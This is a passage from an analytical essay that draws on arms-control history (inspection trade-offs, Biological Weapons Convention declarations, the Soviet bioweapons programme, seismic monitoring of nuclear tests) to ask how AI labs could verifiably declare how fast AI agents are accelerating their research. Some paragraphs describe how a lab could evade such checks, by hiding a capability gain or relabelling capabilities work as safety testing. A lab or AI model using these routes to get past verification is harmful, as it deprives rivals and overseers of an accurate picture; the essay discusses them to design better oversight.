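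In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme version of the problem, which is how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. They think such an advantage is far from certain. Sunk and installment costs work badly in this case because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone until it has the advantage, so it will accept at least as large a loss to look restrained. Spence's example depends on the opposite condition. Tied hands work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain, and a state that powerful may no longer care what its audiences think.

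Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow that a state would forfeit if it broke its word. An escrow would raise *L* for a lab too, although someone would still have to catch the lab lying. Patell and Guest also point out that intentions can change with leaders or with power itself, so an honest signal may be out of date within months. Regular contact helps a little, which is an argument for repeating declarations even if each one is weak. Reassurance can be partial, as long as it keeps an adversary below the point at which it would act.

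### Why arms control is rare

Most of these signals depend on detection, so letting the rival inspect the research would strengthen them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states usually can't agree to such inspection because the access needed to reassure a rival also reveals too much.

In their model, one state may secretly invest in arms while another watches. The investment costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watcher still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount for time, the first state will keep to a deal if

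[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λW* − *k*,

where *S* is the value of the deal that it would forfeit and *W* is what the new arms would add to its position. This is a more detailed version of the comparison between *qL* and *G*. The bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

If spies and satellites already make *τ* high enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in, and they will also learn things that improve the watcher's chances in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, the watcher would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. No deal is possible if the access needed for assurance is more than the inspected state can safely give. Coe and Vaynman also showed that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however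 tempting it was to cheat.

The same thing can happen in the race between labs. In the earlier table, B got 4 if both labs slowed and 3 if it raced while A slowed. Suppose B's inspectors learn A's training methods, and using them raises B's payoff from racing while A slows to 5. B will now race even if it is certain that A is slowing. A can foresee this and will refuse the inspection, and B may take the refusal as a sign that A is racing.

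Coe and Vaynman think Iraq faced this problem. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

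Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production quickly and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stores were. The parties to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles accepted inspections only after negotiators narrowed them. For example, a new sensor at a missile factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

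The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't establish how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Does the argument fit AI research?

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or hard to distinguish from permitted work, and when other secrets are kept nearby. Automated AI research has most of these features. Data centres are large and slow to build, like battleships, but the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run research agents at night. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In AI research the overlap is close to total, since an agent that tests a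 model for safety may use the same tools as one that makes it more capable.

Secrets are also harder to separate from evidence in AI research than they were in Iraq, where the two happened to be in the same buildings. To judge whether a person or an AI agent led an experiment, an outsider has to read the record of the experiment, which may contain the idea a rival wants. For this reason, some labs let assessors in but keep the right to redact the assessors' reports.

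The model is too optimistic about detection when applied to AI. It assumes everyone learns at once when an investment in arms succeeds, because a newly armed state wants to use its leverage. But a lab may prefer to keep its success quiet and use the stronger AI model for more research. Detection then depends on *τ* alone, so with *λ* at 0.3 and *τ* at 0.1, the chance of exposure in a given period falls from 37% to 10%.

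In other respects, labs within one country are better placed than states, because they share courts and a government and can bind an assessor by contract. Coe and Vaynman say that a third-party monitor could in principle remove the trade-off if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. American and Chinese labs have much less shared law and government to rely on, so the original argument applies to them almost unchanged. Even so, hostile states sometimes accept intrusive checks. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leadership, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

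How much a rival learns also depends on what the lab declares. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. A lab's total compute is closer to the first case. AI's share of the lab's research decisions is closer to the second, although a rival would learn more from it about whether people still direct the work.

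## What did declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention achieve?

The Biological Weapons Convention is a 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 members. Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly declarations about their biological work, which no inspector has the right to check. For the first several years, the Soviet Union filed its declarations while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biology is the closest match to AI research in the history of arms control, because in both fields the same work can serve peaceful or hostile ends, needs little space and is easy to relabel.

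### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, which cost $300 million a year, in 1969, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*. American officials doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had already given up the weapons, so it had little to lose by signing a treaty that nobody could verify. Members that suspect a breach can consult one another or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto on the Council.

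The Soviet Union had no way to check Nixon's renunciation either, and American agencies gave Moscow a reason to doubt it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Milton Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, describes a disinformation campaign that the FBI and the US Army had run against Soviet intelligence since 1965. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that a covert offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the campaign ended by the middle of that year. Later Soviet documents do not show whether the campaign affected policy.

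The members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information annually to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and experts drew up the first forms the following year. In 1991 the members expanded the exchange to cover defence research, past weapons programmes, legislation and vaccine plants. In 2011 they simplified some forms and abolished the one on contacts between scientists. Members still disagree about whether filing is compulsory, since the treaty does not mention it and the 1986 agreement is only "politically binding".

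### What states declare

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) explains the six remaining forms. For each form, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on a cover page.

| Form | What a state reports | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Each maximum-containment laboratory: its owner, address, funding, size and the microbes it handles | Little, since international manuals define this level of containment |
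| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes: aims, budgets, contractors, sites and staff | What counts as defence, and which sites give it "a substantial proportion" of their resources |
| B | Outbreaks that "deviate from the normal pattern" | What is normal |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Which research bears directly on the treaty |
| E | Laws and regulations on weapons, trade in microbes and laboratory safety | Little, but a law may exist without anyone enforcing it |
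| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 | Where defence ended and offence began |
| G | Plants that make vaccines | Little |

Many of the answers in the declarations are concrete. In one example from the guide, a German military institute reported 65 staff, 1,325 square metres of laboratories and spending of about €5 million in 2011. A visitor could check all of that in a day, but a weapons laboratory might have the same floor area and number of microbiologists.

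The answers that reveal most about a laboratory's purpose depend on judgement. The 2011 conference conceded that no universal standard exists for what counts as an abnormal outbreak. Britain reported its 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease as an escape from a laboratory, but a less candid government could have called the source unknown. Similarly, a state that spread a defence programme over many sites could argue that no site devoted a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme.

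The United States interpreted "defence" broadly. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. Officials considered both projects defensive because they helped to assess what an enemy could do. The United States had left them out of its declarations, and it would probably have been alarmed to discover the same projects in Russia.

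### Who files, and who reads

Participation was poor for decades. Trapp (2011), in *Review ... and what next?*, counted 30 returns (completed sets of forms) in 1987 and 71 in 2010. The first year in which more than half of the members filed was 2021. The total reached 104 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of members. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, a UN office with four staff, collects the forms and helps states to complete them. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), it reported 108 returns by 12 September 2025 and expected a new record. Its training sessions helped to cut the number of members that had never filed from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

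Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that only 31 of the 104 returns from 2023 were public. Only member states could read the rest, so independent researchers could not compare them with scientific papers, company records or satellite images.

Governments can read all the returns but seldom do. In late 2024 the unit polled about 60 national officials responsible for the treaty, and its chief, Daniel Feakes, presented the answers at a Geneva meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Of those who responded, 29% never read other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% regularly did. Feakes acknowledged that the sample may not be representative, but these officials had the most reason to read the returns. He also told the meeting that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute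 for verification", and that they were not designed for judging compliance.

Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts in 2023 and early 2024, most of them from national delegations. Many worried that declarations were incomplete or wrong, sometimes deliberately. Several thought that states shared only what they wanted to, and some said that states rarely included anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. Honest mistakes were also common, because ministries interpret terms such as "biodefence" differently and officials may not know about every relevant laboratory. There is no formal procedure for reviewing a declaration and asking the state that submitted it about discrepancies, so readers cannot easily tell whether an error was deliberate.

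The forms are also out of date. They concentrate on maximum-containment laboratories, although researchers can do much of the most worrying work at lower levels of containment. Modern methods need less space and fewer people, so floor area and staff numbers are less informative than they were in the 1980s. Extending the forms to more laboratories would help, but it would make filing more work, and several experts feared that fewer states would then take part.

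### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons work after signing the treaty. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines for civilians, while a directorate of the military's General Staff ran the rest. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and were still telling American scientists this in 1988, a year after their government began filing declarations.

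The early forms made concealment easy. Until 1991 they covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts, but not defence programmes or past weapons work. A government could give a laboratory's correct name and address and describe its weapons work as vaccine research. Russia told the 2025 Geneva meeting that it had filed declarations every year since 1987, a period that includes years of the secret programme.

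Defectors from the programme exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a far larger effort than Western governments had suspected, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat later known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992 and described factories that could produce anthrax by the tonne. Even they knew only part of the programme, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

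Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts said the fermenters and aerosol chambers were for vaccines and defence. That September, the Soviet Union was among the countries that submitted statements on their own compliance to the review conference. In April 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin banned offensive research in Russia. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of documents, includes a headline from the newspaper Izvestiya concluding that the work had been going on and "we were deceived".

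Russia then declared on Form F that an offensive programme had existed from 1946 to March 1992. This is probably the most important declaration any member has made, but it came after the defections and Yeltsin's public admission. American and British officials considered it incomplete. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet biological weapons program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, concluded that Yeltsin's subordinates did not obey the ban.

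### Why the visits stopped

Under a trilateral agreement reached in September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States could visit any non-military biological site in one another's countries, take samples, interview staff and record what they saw. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had settled the rules.

American and British teams toured Russian civilian sites over the next year and a half. In early 1994, Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including a wartime germ-weapons plant that the drug company Pfizer had taken over. Each side found equipment that it considered suspicious but the other considered ordinary. The visits also made American drug companies more anxious that foreign inspectors would see their commercial secrets.

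The process broke down in the mid-1990s. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity, and the three governments never agreed on terms for entering its military laboratories, where the most serious suspicions lay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the result "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Outsiders do not know what has happened at three of the laboratories since 1992. Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme, or the situation may be better than people fear. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Russian government denies having any such programme.

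Coe and Vaynman argue that useful inspections can reveal too much, which explains some of this failure, but Russia may also have had a violation to hide. The visits ended before anyone reached the sites that might have shown which motive mattered more.

### The protocol that failed

Members had already concluded that the declarations were too weak and begun looking for something stronger. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, traces the effort to 1991, when members began exploring a legally binding protocol. Formal negotiations started in the mid-1990s.

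The protocol would have made declarations compulsory and added visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body, would have required each state to declare "[all]" facilities taking part in its biological defence programme. The square brackets meant that members had not yet agreed on the word "all". Kenyon, Pearson and Sims, in *Article IX*, nevertheless saw a clear political will to finish the protocol before the 2001 review conference.

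In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no redrafting would fix it. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to prove compliance to be useful. A cheat would have to keep a false account consistent from year to year and in front of visitors, and other states could ask for an explanation when something looked odd. Experience from 1991 gave both arguments some support, since Soviet hosts had talked their way through four visits but the visitors had left more suspicious than before.

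The talks stopped because the group worked by consensus. CBW Events, which chronicles the treaty's meetings, notes that the talks could otherwise have continued, as several delegates wanted.

### Visits by invitation, and the talks in 2026

Some states have since opened their laboratories voluntarily. In a peer review, a government invites foreign experts to examine its laws and tour a few sites. France held the first in Paris in 2013. In 2018, Georgia invited experts to a laboratory that Russia had accused of hosting secret American weapons work, but Russia did not send anyone.

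The host decides who comes and what they see, so a favorable report is weak evidence about the sites left off the tour. CBW Events reported that some members consider this kind of exercise a distraction from formal verification, while others consider it a way to test ideas for verification.

A working group that members set up in 2022 has been trying again to strengthen the treaty. Progress has been slow, and the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not even adopt a programme of work that December. According to CBW Events, about a dozen delegations spoke about the problem and none explicitly supported Russia's position, but consensus rules prevented them from outvoting Russia.

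The group came closer to a deal in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. They had settled the section on declarations and most of the wording on verification, but the verification text is mostly about what a further working group would discuss. Members still disagreed about whether any eventual arrangement could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States was also resisting some of the language. The agreed paragraphs will lapse if members reject the whole report. The group's last scheduled session is from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

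Even the design of the forms has caused conflict. Russia wants states to declare military biological work abroad. This is a real gap in the forms, but Russia proposed the change after accusing the United States of illegal biological work in Ukraine. The Trench's *The BWTC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* describes that campaign. Several of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed considered the proposal politically motivated. One was interested in the information but feared that it would be used for disinformation.

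### Useful habits or false comfort?

The best argument for the declarations is that they help honest states. Delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a return taught them what their own laboratories were doing, which officials to call, and where their laws had gaps. Sixty-three states filed in each of the six years to 2025, so many states now have people who know how to compile a return. If members ever agree on inspections, inspectors could start with these people and their lists of sites.

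Supporters also value the returns as a baseline that can later help expose a lie, though there is less evidence for this benefit. Russia's Form F makes it harder for a later government to deny that the Soviet programme existed, but defectors had exposed the programme before Russia declared it. A baseline can also stay wrong for years. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, examined why South Africa had never revised its declaration about the apartheid government's biological weapons programme, even long after the government changed.

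Critics fear that the declarations make the treaty look more effective than it is. They did little to reassure American officials about the Soviet Union, whose government those officials had been pressing about Sverdlovsk since 1980. Countries without large intelligence services had less other information and may have been more reassured. But few people read the declarations, so they are unlikely to have misled many. The greater harm may have been delay, if governments treated the declarations as a substitute for the checks they could not agree on.

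On balance, the declarations made honest states somewhat easier to understand but did almost nothing to expose dishonest ones. A state that is hiding weapons can still file on time, so filing on time is almost no evidence that a state is complying.

### What labs could do differently

If a pace declaration covered only "capabilities research", an AI lab could classify an experiment as safety testing as easily as Soviet hosts at Biopreparat classified a fermenter as vaccine equipment. It would be safer to declare all the compute research agents use, whatever its stated purpose, and then break down the total. Terms that need judgement, such as whether AI "led" a project, should come with worked examples that every lab applies the same way.

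Someone also has to read the declarations and be entitled to ask questions about them. This should be easier for AI, because only a handful of labs are at the frontier and a staff of four could study every declaration closely. The convention's forms have stayed largely unchanged since 1991 because revising them requires consensus, so the labs could let a majority of participants revise theirs.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about what a declaration omits. The treaty had been in force for 14 years before Pasechnik defected, and employees should be able to correct a false declaration without fleeing their country. A lab could give its researchers a protected way to tell an outside body that a declaration is wrong. This would not expose every false declaration, because a lab can divide secrets among its employees as Biopreparat did, but it would make signing one riskier.

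Labs would also have to report much more often than states do. Each state's declaration is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so the oldest events in it may be more than 15 months old. On that timetable, rivals would not learn until April 2027 how sharply Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose between February and August 2026.

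## What did seismic monitoring show about checking a rival from a distance?

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that rivals can record with instruments in other countries, and the state that sets it off can't prevent this. This made nuclear tests much easier to check than biological laboratories, but the United States and the Soviet Union still spent about thirty years disagreeing over how to interpret the waves.

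### One test to learn from

Governments began discussing a nuclear test ban in the mid-1950s, after fallout from tests in the atmosphere landed on other countries. In July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a country could secretly violate one. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the experts agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder because the experts had data from only one, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, or the energy of about 1,700 tonnes of TNT.

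The delegates accepted only one test for telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. The Western delegates did not want to depend on Soviet-run stations, since someone could reverse the reading by switching a few wires. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 stations, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

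Inspectors would have to visit the sites of tremors that remained unexplained. Soviet experts expected about 20 such tremors a year at five kilotons or more, and American experts expected 100. The estimates got worse in 1959, when Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

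Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker, an effect called decoupling. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban was spending money on ways to get around it.

By 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. President Kennedy later lowered the American demand to between eight and ten, and records of the ENDC, the Geneva committee that had taken over the talks, show a further American offer of seven. Khrushchev would not go above three because he expected the inspectors to spy. In 1963 the two governments and Britain dropped the question of inspections and signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

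The two sides had also stopped testing while they talked. In August 1961 the Soviet Union ended its moratorium. Three days after rejecting an American offer, it began its largest test series yet, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. Seismometers could confirm that nobody was testing underground, but they could not detect preparations for a test.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

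The direction of first movement turned out to be a poor guide because background noise often hides it. Seismologists found a much better method in the 1960s, but too late for the 1963 treaty.

Seismologists started by comparing the times at which waves reached different stations, which gave the location and depth of each event. They treated anything more than 30 kilometres down as an earthquake, since nobody can drill that far, and also ruled out events more than 25 kilometres out to sea. These two rules eliminated about 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above.

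For the rest, seismologists compare body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. In data from Nevada, an earthquake's surface waves were on average 0.8 magnitude units stronger than those of an explosion with equally strong body waves. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves were about six times (10^0.8) as large.

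The method still needs good data about the ground between the source and the sensors. In 1961 the United States set off Gnome, a three-kiloton test, 350 metres below New Mexico. The seismic estimate put it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, which would have made it an earthquake. An earthquake could also be mistaken for a test. In August 1986, during another Soviet moratorium, a tremor occurred near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith reported in *Geosciences* that data from stations in the region were inconclusive, but data from more distant stations showed it was an earthquake.

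### From magnitude to yield

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Stations around the world could easily detect and identify explosions of that size, so the only problem was measuring them. One published formula for the Nevada test site, which Richards and Zavales quote, is

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A test at the limit would therefore have a magnitude of 5.68.

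However, the upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in body waves. The ground beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits them better. A later formula for part of that site is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

so a 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get a log₁₀ *Y* of 2.67, or about 470 kilotons. A perfectly legal Soviet test would seem to be three times the limit, and any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

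American officials had reason to know this from a 1965 test in Alaska, which had a yield of 80 kilotons when the Nevada formula gave 300. But when the limit came into effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above its 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers conceded that the readings needed correcting for the rock, but they chose only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not missing a violation. The formulas the government used are classified, but under the two published ones, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would still look like about 265 kilotons after half the correction.

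From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit on the size of nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, attribute these accusations to the low correction used in estimating the size of Soviet tests from seismic data. With the best correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would explain if every test had been legal. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group trying to show that a complete test ban could be verified. Still, several technical reviews at the time also found no basis for the charge.

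### How officials used the uncertainty

The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. This was misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and so appearing legal, and an equal chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both appearing legal would be 1 in 1,600.

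That protection works only against random error, because a wrong correction for the rock shifts every reading in the same direction.

Random error is easier to reduce. If *Z* independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, combining them gives an uncertainty factor of 2^(1/√*Z*), which is 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Seismologists could have combined body waves, surface waves and waves that travel through the crust. But the government had not formally adopted combined estimates, so policymakers kept hearing that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

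In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States couldn't verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. By that reasoning, a country could be found guilty because its accuser had poor instruments. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether testing limits could be verified also opposed further limits.

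### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

On 28 May 1986, the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the project as a way to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to improve yield estimates. The Americans installed the first station that July, according to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

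The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so in September 1987 the joint team set off three large chemical explosions to see how well seismic waves travelled through the region. Soviet scientists then brought seismometers to Nevada for a similar experiment. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* quotes the NRDC's Thomas Cochran as concluding that the Russians would find it harder to monitor a ban than the Americans would. This fits what seismologists knew about the ground under Nevada.

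The project showed that Moscow would let foreign scientists run instruments next to its most important test site. It could not by itself show whether earlier Soviet tests had been legal. A Russian history by Амрамина and Пилипенко, *Советско-американский проект*, credits the project with proving accusations of illegal testing mistaken and getting the official talks moving. This is probably too generous, as the US government was still making the accusations two years later. In 1987 the White House also rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while its officials complained that they lacked data from Soviet territory.

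### Each side measures the other's bomb, 1988

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Before a test, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

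In August and September 1988, each government let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions in this way. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX, the method the United States had demanded, gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and the excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error. Readings of Soviet tests had rarely been given the same benefit of the doubt.

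Scientists also used seismic waves to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined body and surface waves and estimated 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used crustal waves recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres and estimated 118 kilotons. Their formula came from Nevada, but this caused little error in this case, probably because crustal waves avoid most of the hot mantle.

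Reagan Library (1988) records the president's judgment that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive. But the experiments also supported what Congress's advisers had concluded that May, that well-calibrated seismic methods were about as accurate. CORRTEX also can't detect secret tests, because it needs a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance. A former Pentagon official wrote that some people in the government liked this limitation, since time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete test ban.

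The experiment was most useful for giving both sides a shared point of reference. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. A seismic array in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and the strength of the crustal waves matched the published yields to within 30%. That agreement alone would not have ruled out a lie. If the Soviets had halved every yield they published, the points would still have formed a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but in a different place. An explosion that both sides had measured on the spot fixed the position of the line, so a rival could use it to interpret years of old recordings. The US Senate approved the 150-kiloton treaty unanimously in September 1990, 16 years after Nixon signed it.

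### The network today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force because nine of the countries that have to ratify it have not, but its monitoring network is already operating. According to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the network, 307 of a planned 337 facilities are working. They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. The experts of 1958 were aiming for a threshold ten times as high.

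North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, dates its six tests to between 2006 and 2017. Kalau (2026), in *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*, writes that the monitoring network has never missed a confirmed test. North Korea announced its tests, so their confirmation did not depend on the network's own detections. But the announcements also make the tests weak evidence about what happens when a country tries to hide one.

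In February 2026 the United States accused China of hiding a nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020 by decoupling the explosion. China called the charge groundless. The United States estimated the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The CTBTO detected two very small events 12 seconds apart but said they were far too weak for it to determine the cause. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, said the waves could have come from an explosion but that earthquakes can produce similar ones. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that only one station had recorded the signal. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at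 Lop Nur*.

The yield is just as uncertain, because the same magnitude can imply different yields in different rock. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes in the Semipalatinsk formula and 36 in the Nevada one, and both formulas come from much larger tests. The US National Academies estimated in a 2012 report that decoupling in hard rock weakens the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. If the event was a decoupled test, its yield could have been anywhere from about 110 to 1,400 tonnes.

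Decoupling is difficult, however. In the 1960s the United States planned a cavity for a 100-tonne shot, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and hadn't started digging. A cheat also can't be sure in advance how much the cavity will muffle the explosion. Seismologists may be able to detect explosions as small as a few tonnes at known test sites, where they have old recordings to compare.

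*Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, argued that even a large network inside a country could not guarantee that it would identify every underground explosion. This is true, so governments have to decide how large a secret test they can tolerate. The treaty allows further checks in disputed cases, but only once it is in force. The United States is studying decoupling on its own. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test.

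### Does AI research produce a similar signal?

Compute is the closest equivalent to a seismic signal in AI research. A lab can't run a large number of research agents without chips and electricity, and outsiders might be able to measure both without reading the lab's code. But a lab's acceleration factor and the share of decisions that AI makes leave no such physical trace, so an outsider still needs the lab's own records.

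Compute is also hard to interpret. Explosions and earthquakes produce different waves because they move rock differently, and a government can't change that. Chips that switch from serving customers to running research agents may draw about as much power as before, and a lab could rearrange its work to hide any telltale difference. Research is also ongoing, unlike a nuclear test, so a rival would be looking for a gradual change in a continuous signal.

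Estimating a lab's progress from its compute would raise the same problem as using Nevada tests to estimate the size of Soviet ones. If a lab's methods need half as much compute for the same gain, a rival that assumed its own methods were typical would think the lab was progressing at half its real speed. The rival would be falsely reassured, whereas this kind of mistake about tests in Kazakhstan led to false accusations.

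Two labs could reduce the error by copying the 1988 experiment. Each would do the same agreed research task while a neutral assessor measured the compute from outside and the improvement from inside. They should also agree beforehand on how to correct the readings and how large an excess counts as a violation, so that neither side can choose a correction to suit its case. But a lab's methods can change within months, unlike the ground under Semipalatinsk. Rivals would most need the calibration when a lab's research was accelerating, but it would also go out of date fastest then.

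## What did reactor transparency show about declarations that can be cross-checked?

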